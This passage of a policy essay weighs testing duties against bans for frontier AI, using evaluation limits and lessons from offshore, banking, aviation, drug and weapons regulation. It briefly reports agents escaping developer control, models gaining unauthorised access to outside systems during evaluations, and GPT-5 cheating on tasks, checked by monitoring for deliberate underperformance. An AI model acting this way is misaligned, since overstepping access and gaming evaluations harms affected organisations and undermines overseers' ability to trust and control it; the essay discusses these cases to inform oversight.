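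Leicht expects transparency duties, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, to survive these shifts because they depend little on how developers build AI. For the same reason, they cannot specify what a developer must do about a particular danger. The third premise is therefore true of very general duties but often false of specific ones, which are the easiest to enforce.

Letting regulators revise a rule's details does more to keep it from becoming outdated than choosing between a duty and a ban. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's compute threshold by a delegated act, which does not require new legislation. It also lets a provider whose model exceeds the threshold show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A legislature could include the same provisions in a ban.

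### Whether testing keeps up

The second premise depends on developers looking for dangers and finding them. Developers can miss dangers in their own systems. OpenAI, for example, learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of its own agents. Developers may also prefer not to look hard, because a worrying result can delay a release, force them to add safeguards and give a future plaintiff evidence. An easy test that the model passes avoids these consequences. A duty to evaluate leaves this incentive in place unless the law also controls the quality of the evaluation.

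Even a developer that tries hard will find that its tests become too easy for new models. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), and models soon became too good for them. For one such model, Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) gives an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. At the low end, the model was barely better than its predecessor, and at the high end, it could do more than a week and a half of full-time work. If a law had imposed extra duties at 24 hours, regulators could not have told whether they applied to this model.

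Forecasts do not fill the gap. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a figure of up to 27 hours, close to her original prediction. The comparison is loose because they used newer and harder tasks, but a well-informed forecaster seems to have made her forecast less accurate by revising it.

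Evaluators can build longer tasks, but doing so is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that *GPQA*, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000 to make, which shocked many academics. The same essay estimates that two human attempts at each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than $1 million. At the same rates, tasks a hundred times longer would cost more than $100 million.

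Time limits these evaluations more than money does. A person would need about 16 months to finish a 2,700-hour task, and at the present rate the models' horizon would grow more than twentyfold in that time. Even an evaluator with an unlimited budget would be comparing people with models that developers had long since replaced. Evaluators will eventually have to find a way to measure difficulty without timing people on whole tasks.

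AI could in principle speed up the evaluators as well. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models have done better at narrower parts of the job. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of the reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-5 detected many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. But METR also drew confidence from OpenAI's own answers to a checklist, and it warned that applying the method to more capable models would take considerable work.

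Evaluation has therefore continued, but it has wider margins of error and relies more on the developer's help. This weakens the second premise but does not refute it. A test that cannot estimate a model's ability to within a factor of ten may still show that the model can do something its developer had ruled out.

### When nobody can act on a warning

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that someone who learns of a danger will act on it, since an evaluation result does not restrain anyone by itself.

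METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 3 times, so even investigators with unusual access could not distinguish a modest speed-up from a dramatic one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR's findings did not oblige Anthropic to slow down.

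Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, but it leaves a legislator who reads the public report with little means of judging METR's conclusion. A regulator could do little better without its own power to demand the evidence.

Information can restrain a company indirectly, through customers, investors, employees or a later lawsuit. These pressures take time and may come too late once a model's weights are public. If the possible harm is severe and quick, a duty to look for it protects the public only when someone also has the authority and willingness to stop a release.

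### Forbidding the outcome

Supporters of bans also argue from rapid change. They say lawmakers can ban an outcome without predicting the method, as they do with general bans on familiar wrongs. For example, a law could forbid developers to cause mass death through their models without setting a compute threshold, choosing a benchmark or defining superintelligence.

An outcome ban can also make companies look for dangers. A developer that expects a heavy penalty for a catastrophe has a reason to test its models thoroughly, and it can change its tests as often as it likes. In that respect, the ban has the flexibility that people usually credit to duties.

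But an outcome ban imposes its penalty after the harm, so it can prevent harm only through deterrence. Shavell's two reasons for doubting liability, limited assets and the chance of escaping blame, apply here too. Prison for executives would add to the deterrent, but a company that honestly believes its model is harmless will release it even under the strictest outcome ban.

Lawmakers can make a ban apply before an outcome occurs by forbidding an unreasonable *risk* of it, as New York's first bill did. The legislature then does not have to forecast how models will develop, but the developer has to estimate the risk from its own model before release, using the same imperfect evaluations that complicate the case for duties. A court may later have to decide whether that estimate was reasonable.

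Courts will sometimes decide wrongly, and a company cannot easily plan for their mistakes. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* argues that unpredictable litigation discourages useful as well as harmful activity. When society gains more from an activity than the company does, it may be worth assessing each firm's risk in advance and setting safety standards accordingly. Firms that meet the standards would then face lower penalties or, in some situations, none. This argument supports testing before release, but today's evaluations are too imprecise to justify removing all liability for firms that pass.

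### An invented example

The following example uses invented numbers to compare a duty to test with a ban. A developer has finished a model that has a 0.05 probability of being dangerous. Releasing the model brings a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous and a benefit of 10 otherwise.

A full ban has an expected value of 0, because nobody releases the model. Free release has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5. The model is very probably harmless, but the 5% chance of disaster outweighs the likely benefit, so the ban is much better.

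A regulator could also require a test that costs 1 and stop every model that fails. The test raises a false alarm for 10% of safe models and catches a share *d* of dangerous ones. Safe models that pass contribute 0.95 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.55, and dangerous models that pass cause an expected loss of 50 × (1 − *d*). After subtracting the cost of the test, the total is 50*d* − 42.45, which is above zero only if *d* is more than about 0.85. A test that catches 95% of dangerous models gives 5.05, which is better than the ban, while one that catches 80% gives −2.45, which is worse.

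If nobody has the power to stop the release, the same test gives −41.5 however accurate it is, because the developer pays for the test and releases the model anyway. The result is the value of free release minus the cost of testing.

A responsible developer might stop without an order, but it could have a financial incentive to continue. With a test that catches 95% of dangerous models, only a third of the models that fail are dangerous, because safe models are much more common. Society would lose about 327 on average from the release of a failed model. But a developer that collects the whole benefit of 10 from a safe model, and would go bankrupt after losing 15, would gain about 1.7 on average by releasing it (two thirds of 10, minus a third of 15).

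The next table changes only the size of the loss.

| Policy | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free release | 4.5 | −40.5 | −490.5 |
| Test that catches 95%, with power to stop | 7.3 | 5.05 | −17.45 |
| Same test without power to stop | 3.5 | −41.5 | −491.5 |

The ban beats free release when the loss is 1,000, but at a loss of 100 it is the worst of the four policies, behind even a test that nobody can act on. At a loss of 10,000 the ban is the best policy, because a test would have to catch about 98.5% of dangerous models to beat it. Disagreements about whether to regulate AI by duty or by ban are therefore often about how bad the worst case is, and two people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions because they estimate it differently.

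In this example, the choice depends on the quality of the test, the power to act on its result and the size of the worst loss. The speed of change matters mainly because it affects the quality of the test. Suppose the test catches 95% of dangerous models when a regulator adopts it, and that this share falls by three percentage points each time the models' horizon doubles. After four doublings, or a little over 14 months at the present rate, the test would catch 83%, and the regulator would do better to ban release than to keep using it. Contrary to the standard argument, rapid change can therefore strengthen the case for a ban, unless evaluators improve the test as quickly as developers improve the models.

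The example favours bans by assuming that everyone obeys. If a rival abroad releases an equally dangerous model, the domestic ban no longer gives 0. The example also understates the case for bans by treating the decision as final. A legislature can lift a ban when better tests arrive, but nobody can reverse a catastrophe, so waiting has a value that the arithmetic leaves out.

The catch rate is the hardest number to obtain. To be 95% confident that a test catches more than 85% of dangerous models, an evaluator would need to see it catch 19 known dangerous models in a row. For 98.5%, the evaluator would need about 200. Nobody has that many frontier models known to be dangerous. Researchers can train models to misbehave on purpose and check whether a test detects this, but a test that finds planted faults may still miss those that arise by accident.

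## How duty-based regulation has worked in other industries

Regulators of oil platforms, food plants and banks also have to guard against failures they cannot reliably test for. Most of them rely on duties to plan, report or submit to inspection, some of which are decades old.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives the standard account of the approach that SB 53 follows. A government can tell firms which equipment or methods to use, which works well if the firms are alike and their technology is stable. It can limit an output such as pollution if it can measure that output cheaply. If neither condition holds, it can require each firm to analyse its own hazards and plan for them, because the firm knows best how its processes could go wrong.

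Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and developers hold most of the technical knowledge. But five to ten companies training similar models differ from one another far less than thousands of food plants do, so a regulator could get to know the whole industry quite quickly. It would have to keep relearning the industry, though, because frontier AI varies mostly over time.

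Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the theory to AI in general. They argue that fixed rules suit AI badly and that firms should instead keep their systems on a "leash" of continuous human oversight. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, would not stop a model from discriminating by postcode. They would still allow narrow fixed rules for well-understood dangers. Where a type of system has a bad record, they would require closer monitoring or even approval of the firm's plan. Much of their case rests on the variety of AI's uses, from cancer screening to film recommendations. That variety matters less for a law about catastrophic risk from a few models.

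Coglianese and Crum also warn that firms may "go through the motions" unless somebody audits them. In 1997 and 1998, for example, the US government began requiring meat and fish processors to identify and control hazards in their own plants. Three years later, Coglianese and Lazer report, most fish processors' plans still broke the rules. Inspectors visited once a year, and about half the time the production line they came to inspect was idle. Meat plants had inspectors on site continuously, but those inspectors could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. In-depth reviews of 47 meat and poultry plants found significant violations at 44.

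Even so, *Salmonella* in meat and poultry fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and the combined incidence of seven bacterial infections fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. The planning duty probably explains only part of these declines, because the government also set limits on *Salmonella* and tested for it.

### Britain's general duty and the offshore safety case

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to protect its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable" and imposes a similar duty towards members of the public whom its work might endanger. Courts expect an employer to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Inspectors can order a firm to stop a dangerous activity before anyone is hurt.

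This duty requires employers to achieve a result, but a test of cost limits how much they must do. Unlike a developer under SB 53, an employer that followed a weak plan could still be guilty.

In 1974, the year the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act was passed, 651 employees died in accidents at work in Great Britain. The yearly number fell by more than 70% over the next three decades. The Act was not the only cause, because deaths were already falling before 1974 and millions of jobs later moved from mines and factories to offices. Its share of the improvement remains uncertain because we cannot observe what would have happened without it.

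The general duty already applied offshore when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in July 1988, killing 167 people. The night crew had started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve. The government department that inspected the platform also promoted oil production, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry found its inspections superficial. Cullen recommended replacing detailed technical rules with a system modelled on the one Norway had introduced after its own platform disaster in 1980.

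Parliament gave the job to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Since the 1990s, each operator has had to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its installation is acceptably safe. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study by an American expert committee, describes how this works. The operator analyses the major hazards and shows how it will control them. It may not begin work until HSE's specialists have scrutinised the case, which they often help to strengthen, so the scheme is partly a conditional ban. Inspectors later spend long periods on site checking whether the operator follows its plan.

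Some precise rules and guidance remain alongside the safety case. HSE's guidance on evacuation by sea, for instance, calls for lifeboat places for 150% of the people on board, unless the operator can justify another standard. An accident does not in itself breach the safety case rules, but it can lead HSE to investigate whether the operator's analysis was rigorous.

No accident on a British platform since Piper Alpha has killed nearly as many people. But major disasters were also rare before the safety case rules. Britain had produced gas offshore for 21 years when Piper Alpha exploded. If disasters had continued at an average of one every 21 years, the chance of none in the 33 years since the rules took effect would still be about one in five (e^(−33/21) ≈ 0.21). The record since then is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that safety cases work.

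The United States tried a lighter version. Its offshore regulator had proposed a planning rule by 2006 but issued it only after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010. The rule at first let operators audit themselves. According to the Transportation Research Board, many operators adopted standard programmes instead of designing their own, and seemed more interested in documents than in practice. The regulator then required outside audits, but it could not accredit the auditors itself and left that to an industry body.

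### Massachusetts and the duty to plan

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 is close to a test of whether planning works by itself. Firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must track how those chemicals move through their plants and write a plan for using less. A state-authorised planner certifies each plan. Firms do not have to carry out their plans, and the public cannot read them.

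The theory is that firms overlook savings because searching for them takes time and money. Once the law makes them search, they may find changes that pay for themselves, such as a process that needs less solvent. The state said the law was partly responsible for a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999 and an 87% fall in emissions. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that many New England states without such a programme also beat the national average for emissions. Reported releases also fell by more than 45% across the country between 1988 and 1994.

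*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 factories, some of which were covered by planning laws for toxic chemicals that 14 states adopted in the 1990s. Factories covered by the laws cut their total releases by more than other factories did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Later reviews of the study put the extra reduction at roughly 30% and noted that it faded after about six years.

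That is a large effect for a duty that does not require a factory to change anything, but the factories reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of these programmes, found that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators could verify the figures. Total weight is also an imperfect measure of harm, since some chemicals are far more dangerous per kilogram than others.

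The fading effect fits the theory, because a factory finds the easy savings in its first plan and fewer in later ones. It also means that a duty only to plan would probably achieve less at a frontier developer than it did in Massachusetts, because using less solvent saves a factory money, but delaying a model or adding a safeguard usually costs a developer money. That is a good reason for SB 53 to require companies to follow their plans as well.

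### Telling people about stolen data

In July 2003, California began requiring companies to tell people when someone had gained unauthorised access to certain unencrypted personal data about them. The trigger was an observable event, and companies could avoid an embarrassing notice by encrypting their records. By 2018 every US state had a similar law.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare identity theft in states before and after they adopted disclosure laws. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

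The true effect may be larger. People who receive a notice are more likely to discover and report a theft, which would hide some of the benefit. A company that has to notify customers in one state may also notify customers in other states, so residents of states without a law benefit too. The true effect may also be smaller, because states that adopted the laws early may have taken other steps against identity theft at the same time.

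A notice is useful when the person who receives it can act on it. Someone whose data has leaked can freeze their credit file or watch their bank account. Members of the public can do very little when they learn that a developer lost control of an agent, so an AI incident report is most useful to a regulator, or to another company that could fix the same security flaw.

### Bank supervision and Silicon Valley Bank

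Bank supervisors can read a bank's internal documents, interview its staff and examine a new product before its launch. They can demand changes when they see a worrying pattern, without waiting for an incident report. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends the same combination of access to information and discretion for AI because supervisors can adjust their demands as they learn. Under that proposal, a law would forbid developers to train models above a compute threshold unless they submitted to supervision.

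There is reasonable evidence that bank supervision reduces risk. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district with banks of the same size elsewhere, which receive less attention from supervisors. The more closely supervised banks held less risky loans and had steadier earnings, without growing more slowly or earning less. This comparison isolates the effect of supervision better than a count of bank failures would, since capital rules, deposit insurance and central bank emergency lending also affect failures.

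But supervisors can see a problem and fail to act. Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

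The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by vice chair Michael Barr, found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had criticised its liquidity management in 2021 and lowered its governance rating in 2022. They then began drafting an enforcement agreement, but the bank failed before they delivered it. Barr concluded that supervisors had not grasped how serious the bank's weaknesses were and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. He attributed this partly to a shift in policy towards less assertive supervision.

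The supervisors had access, legal power and several correct warnings, but no deadline after which the bank would face a penalty or a limit on its growth. Wills lists excessive deference to industry among the risks of supervision, and considers this risk greatest where companies pay much higher salaries than the government, as AI developers do.

### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to check compliance on its behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing early in the certification of the 737 MAX, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

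The fatal flaw was in software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key FAA engineers and the group that set pilot training did not. That group agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

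Boeing admitted, in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged. A US House committee found that Boeing had also withheld a 2012 test result. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in error, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Four Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew of this result, and none told the agency.

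A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

Delegation failed because the people doing the checking worked for Boeing, and the FAA did not know enough to notice what they left out. More people died because the agency hesitated after the first crash. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and barred manufacturers' managers from interfering with them. The outside auditors that Illinois will require are more independent than Boeing employees, but no expert regulator will review the auditors' work.

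### Who checks, who learns and who pays

The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of the American study of high-hazard industries, finds a lack of systematic research on which types of regulation work and under what conditions. Still, the stronger regimes have three advantages: inspectors with skill and power, frequent feedback from failures, and sanctions that firms fear. The table compares these regimes with SB 53.

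| Regime | Who checks | Feedback from failures | What a firm can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore safety case | Government specialists | Frequent leaks and near misses, rare disasters | Permission to operate |
| Massachusetts planning law | State-authorised planner | Yearly figures on chemical use and releases | Little, if it files a plan |
| Breach notification | Mostly nobody, until a breach | Many breaches a year | Customers and the cost of notices |
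| Bank supervision | Government examiners | Regular loan losses, and bank failures in most years | Control of the bank |
| SB 53 | Nobody routinely | Very few reportable incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |

The Massachusetts law and the breach laws had some effect without strong inspectors, partly because companies had their own reasons to act. Factories saved money on chemicals, and companies wanted to avoid the humiliation of telling customers about a breach. Neither motive would be strong enough to make a frontier developer give up a lead over its rivals.

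Inspection is the easiest of the three advantages to reproduce for frontier AI, because there are few companies to inspect. HSE's offshore division had about 125 staff for roughly 320 installations when the Transportation Research Board studied it. With the same number of staff, a regulator of ten AI developers would have about a dozen people for each. In American meat safety, the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review every plant's plan. If ten AI developers each revised their safety framework twice a year, the regulator would have 20 frameworks a year to review.

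Hiring those inspectors would be harder, since AI companies pay far more than governments do. But the state could charge the companies for their own supervision, as many bank regulators do. If each of 125 specialists cost $1 million a year, ten developers would owe $12.5 million each. That is 2.5% of revenue for the smallest company covered by SB 53's framework duty, and a tiny fraction for the largest. Wills adds that public service can attract talented people by giving them real authority over important decisions.

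Lack of feedback is a more serious problem. Britain still records more than 100 deaths at work each year, and inspectors can learn from them where to look. Frontier AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, and a regulator should not have to wait for one. It can study near misses, as offshore regulators do. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a system for reporting adverse events, partly because existing agencies might already have the powers to deal with the problems reported.

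AI developers have near misses to study. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found four incidents (about one per 35,000 transcripts) in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its importance only after an audit in July. An inspector already comparing such reports across companies might have recognised the pattern sooner.

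However, regulators can learn less from near misses in AI than from those on oil platforms. A leaking valve on one platform is good evidence about the same valve on another, and both may stay in service for 20 years. But a developer may replace a model within months, and its successor may fail in a different way. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly warned in September that stopping the intrusion gives no assurance that humans can keep control of more capable systems. The National Academies similarly caution that near-miss data in heavy industry may not track the risk of disaster closely enough to justify binding targets, though it can help regulators see whether their methods are working.

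It is hard to set penalties high enough to deter large companies. Boeing's criminal penalty over the 737 MAX was $243.6 million, or about 0.24% of its 2018 revenue. The 20-month grounding cost it about $20 billion, roughly 80 times as much. A frontier developer would likewise fear an order to withdraw its best model far more than a fine of $1 million. The European AI Office can order a withdrawal, but SB 53 gives California no such power.

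Fines and groundings also have to come early enough to prevent a catastrophe. Offshore safety and aircraft certification improved after disasters that killed hundreds of people. Regulators could learn from those disasters because the damage, though terrible, was limited, but the damage from an AI catastrophe might not be. The practice most worth copying is therefore HSE's review of a safety case before work begins, and regulators of new drugs and nuclear reactors go further.

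### The objection that these industries change slowly

A critic can fairly say that oil platforms, factories and aircraft change too slowly to be a guide to AI. A deepwater oil project can take ten years to start producing, which gives a regulator plenty of time to review the plans. In that time, a frontier developer would have replaced its models many times.

A duty can outlast the technology it was written for if it describes a hazard or an event and leaves the method open. Britain's general duty of workplace safety dates from 1974 and applies without amendment to warehouse robots. California wrote its breach law before smartphones and cloud storage were common, and its central requirement, to tell people when someone steals their data, still makes sense. Bank supervisors deal with financial products that did not exist when legislators gave them their powers.

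This addresses the worry that rules will become outdated, but not the worry that supervisors will act too slowly. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in two years while its supervisors wrote findings and drafted an agreement, and it then lost a quarter of its deposits in a day. The supervisors' powers were broad enough to cover everything the bank did wrong, but they worked more slowly than the bank grew. Frontier AI is changing even faster than the bank did.

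Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each developer publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one, so that outsiders can see when checking falls behind. They also point to stock exchanges, which halt trading automatically when prices move past a preset level. A supervisor of AI developers could set similar automatic triggers. If a model escaped its test environment, for instance, the developer would have to suspend the tests at once and could resume them only after the supervisor had examined the cause. The supervisor would not lose time arguing with the company first, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did with the bank.

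## How bans have worked in other fields

An automatic suspension of unsafe tests would be a small, temporary ban. In other fields, governments have banned much more, including recreational drugs, industrial chemicals, whole classes of weapons and some experiments on viruses. How well these bans worked has depended partly on how quickly people could replace the banned thing with something similar. A chemist can alter a drug molecule in weeks, but an appliance maker may need years to redesign a refrigerator around a different gas.

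### Britain's blanket ban on new drugs

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 controls the drugs on a list, which ministers extend on the advice of a scientific council. In the late 2000s, laboratories, most of them overseas, began to produce drugs that imitated cannabis or ecstasy but differed just enough that the list did not cover them. British shops sold them openly as "legal highs". Ministers listed whole families of related molecules as well as single drugs, and the Act came to cover more than 500 of the new substances, according to the Home Office (2018). By December 2016, ministers were adding what officials called the third generation of synthetic cannabinoids.

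The Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since 26 May 2016, bans the whole category instead. Nobody may make, import or supply for human consumption any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect", unless the Act exempts it. The exemptions include alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs already on the 1971 list. A supplier can go to prison for up to seven years. Possession is an offence only in a custodial institution.

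The open trade in new psychoactive substances collapsed after the UK banned their sale in 2016. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that 31 specialist shops had closed within six months and another 332 retailers had stopped selling the drugs. Many stopped before the Act took effect, and the courts issued no orders against sellers or shops under its civil powers. The share of people aged 16 to 24 who had taken one of these drugs in the past year also fell, from 2.6% to 1.2% in the national crime survey. The review concluded that the ban was probably the main reason, because overall drug use had not fallen.

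The effect on harm was less clear. Enquiries to the poisons service about these drugs fell, but they had begun to fall before the ban. Deaths linked to the drugs fell in England and Wales but rose sharply in Scotland. Street dealers took over much of the trade, synthetic cannabinoids became stronger, and their use stayed high among prisoners and homeless people. The ban covered the whole country at once, so the Home Office had no comparison group, and it was also assessing its own government's law.

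The Act was supposed to end the "cat and mouse" game between chemists and legislators, but new drugs kept appearing. Chemists still had reason to invent drugs that were not on the 1971 list, which carries heavier penalties, or on other countries' lists. *An Evaluation of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (Burgess, 2021) argues that the law failed to achieve any of its main goals. The paper is right about the invention of new drugs, but the Act did end the shop trade.

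The broad definition also gave prosecutors more to prove. When a law lists the banned drugs, a laboratory only has to identify the molecule. The 2016 Act also requires the prosecution to show that the substance affects the mind by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, which takes new laboratory work if nobody has tested the compound. Defendants argued that test-tube results did not prove an effect on people, that nitrous oxide (laughing gas) was an exempt medicine, and that it was not psychoactive. The courts rejected these arguments, but the Court of Appeal did not settle the last one until 2018, two years after the ban began.

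Kaplow described this trade-off, in which a standard saves work for the legislature and creates it for the courts. Britain now uses both methods. Ministers moved 29 drugs from the blanket ban to the 1971 list in June 2017 and added nitrous oxide in 2023, which made possessing it for its effects a crime.

### A substitute for bisphenol A

Legal substitutes can defeat a ban's purpose as thoroughly as an illegal market can. Many shop receipts used to contain bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical that develops the print on heat-sensitive paper and can disrupt hormones. Since January 2020, the EU has limited BPA in such paper to 0.02% by weight.

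Paper makers switched to bisphenol S, a close chemical relative of bisphenol A. The European Chemicals Agency found that the amount of paper using it on the EU market nearly doubled in a year, to about 187,000 tonnes in 2019. In January 2023 the EU identified bisphenol S as a substance of very high concern because it damages reproduction and disrupts hormones. The manufacturers had obeyed the law, but cashiers who handled receipts all day were still exposed to a suspect chemical. Toxicologists call this kind of replacement "regrettable substitution".

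When the EU banned BPA in food packaging in December 2024, it also banned other bisphenols that it had officially classified as hazardous in specified ways. Manufacturers can no longer replace BPA with a bisphenol that regulators already know to be harmful, but they may still use one that regulators have not yet assessed.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans until scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to freeze the use of three related gases and to cut the use of five CFCs in stages, to half the 1986 level from mid-1998.

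The Montreal Protocol's drafters expected the science to change. Article 2 allows member countries to use scientific assessments to decide on further cuts to substances the treaty already controls. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. The decision binds every member about six months later, without ratification by national parliaments.

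Governments soon used this power. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut in CFC use with a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992, little more than five years after the treaty was signed, they moved the date for developed countries to January 1996, which was earlier than the original deadline for the 50% cut. The quick procedure can change limits and deadlines only for substances already listed. Adding a substance requires an amendment, which takes longer and binds only the countries that ratify it.

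Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol controls. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* reports projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

The ban came with extensive duties. Each country reports its production, imports and exports every year, and members restrict trade in the controlled substances with countries outside the treaty. Richer countries pay into a fund that covers developing countries' extra costs. Megumi Seki, an official at the treaty's secretariat, described the fund to Mongabay as a pillar of the treaty's success. It also helped that a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs and that workable alternatives arrived quickly, conditions the drafters could not have created.

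Even so, self-reporting was not enough. Every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010, and reported production was close to zero. In 2018, scientists who measure gases in the atmosphere announced that emissions had been rising since about 2012. They could detect the cheating because CFC-11 builds up in the air, which anyone can sample. Other researchers traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

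The Protocol also led to a regrettable substitution. Industry replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer, but some HFCs trap more than a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016, governments amended the Protocol to cover HFCs. They chose to reduce these gases rather than eliminate them because some uses still had no alternative, Seki told Mongabay.

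### Two treaties on weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention both define what they ban by its purpose. The biological treaty, in force since 1975, forbids countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It doesn't list specific agents, so it also covers new pathogens created for use as weapons.

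The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, had a veto there. The Soviet Union broke the treaty. It set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation, in the early 1970s, and its secret programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on agents including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

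Governments later spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories without catching cheats. Since then, the treaty has relied on a support staff of three or four people and on yearly declarations that many members do not file.

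The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has about 500 staff. The treaty treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Three lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals countries must declare and open to inspection. The ban also covers chemicals that are not on these lists, such as chlorine, whose use as a weapon in Syria was a breach, as Chemistry World points out.

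By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members had declared, a total of more than 72,000 tonnes. That total does not include weapons that governments hid. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine.

#### Adding the Novichok agents

In March 2018 a former Russian spy and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed in secret. The general ban already made the attack illegal, but Novichoks were on none of the schedules, so countries had no specific duty to declare them. The toxicologist Alastair Hay told Chemistry World that listing them gave the OPCW the right to monitor even milligram quantities.

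The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed the change in October 2018, and members approved it 13 months later (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). The new listings were the first additions in the treaty's history. They took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack, and brought declaration duties and inspections, which OPCW (2020) set out for governments.

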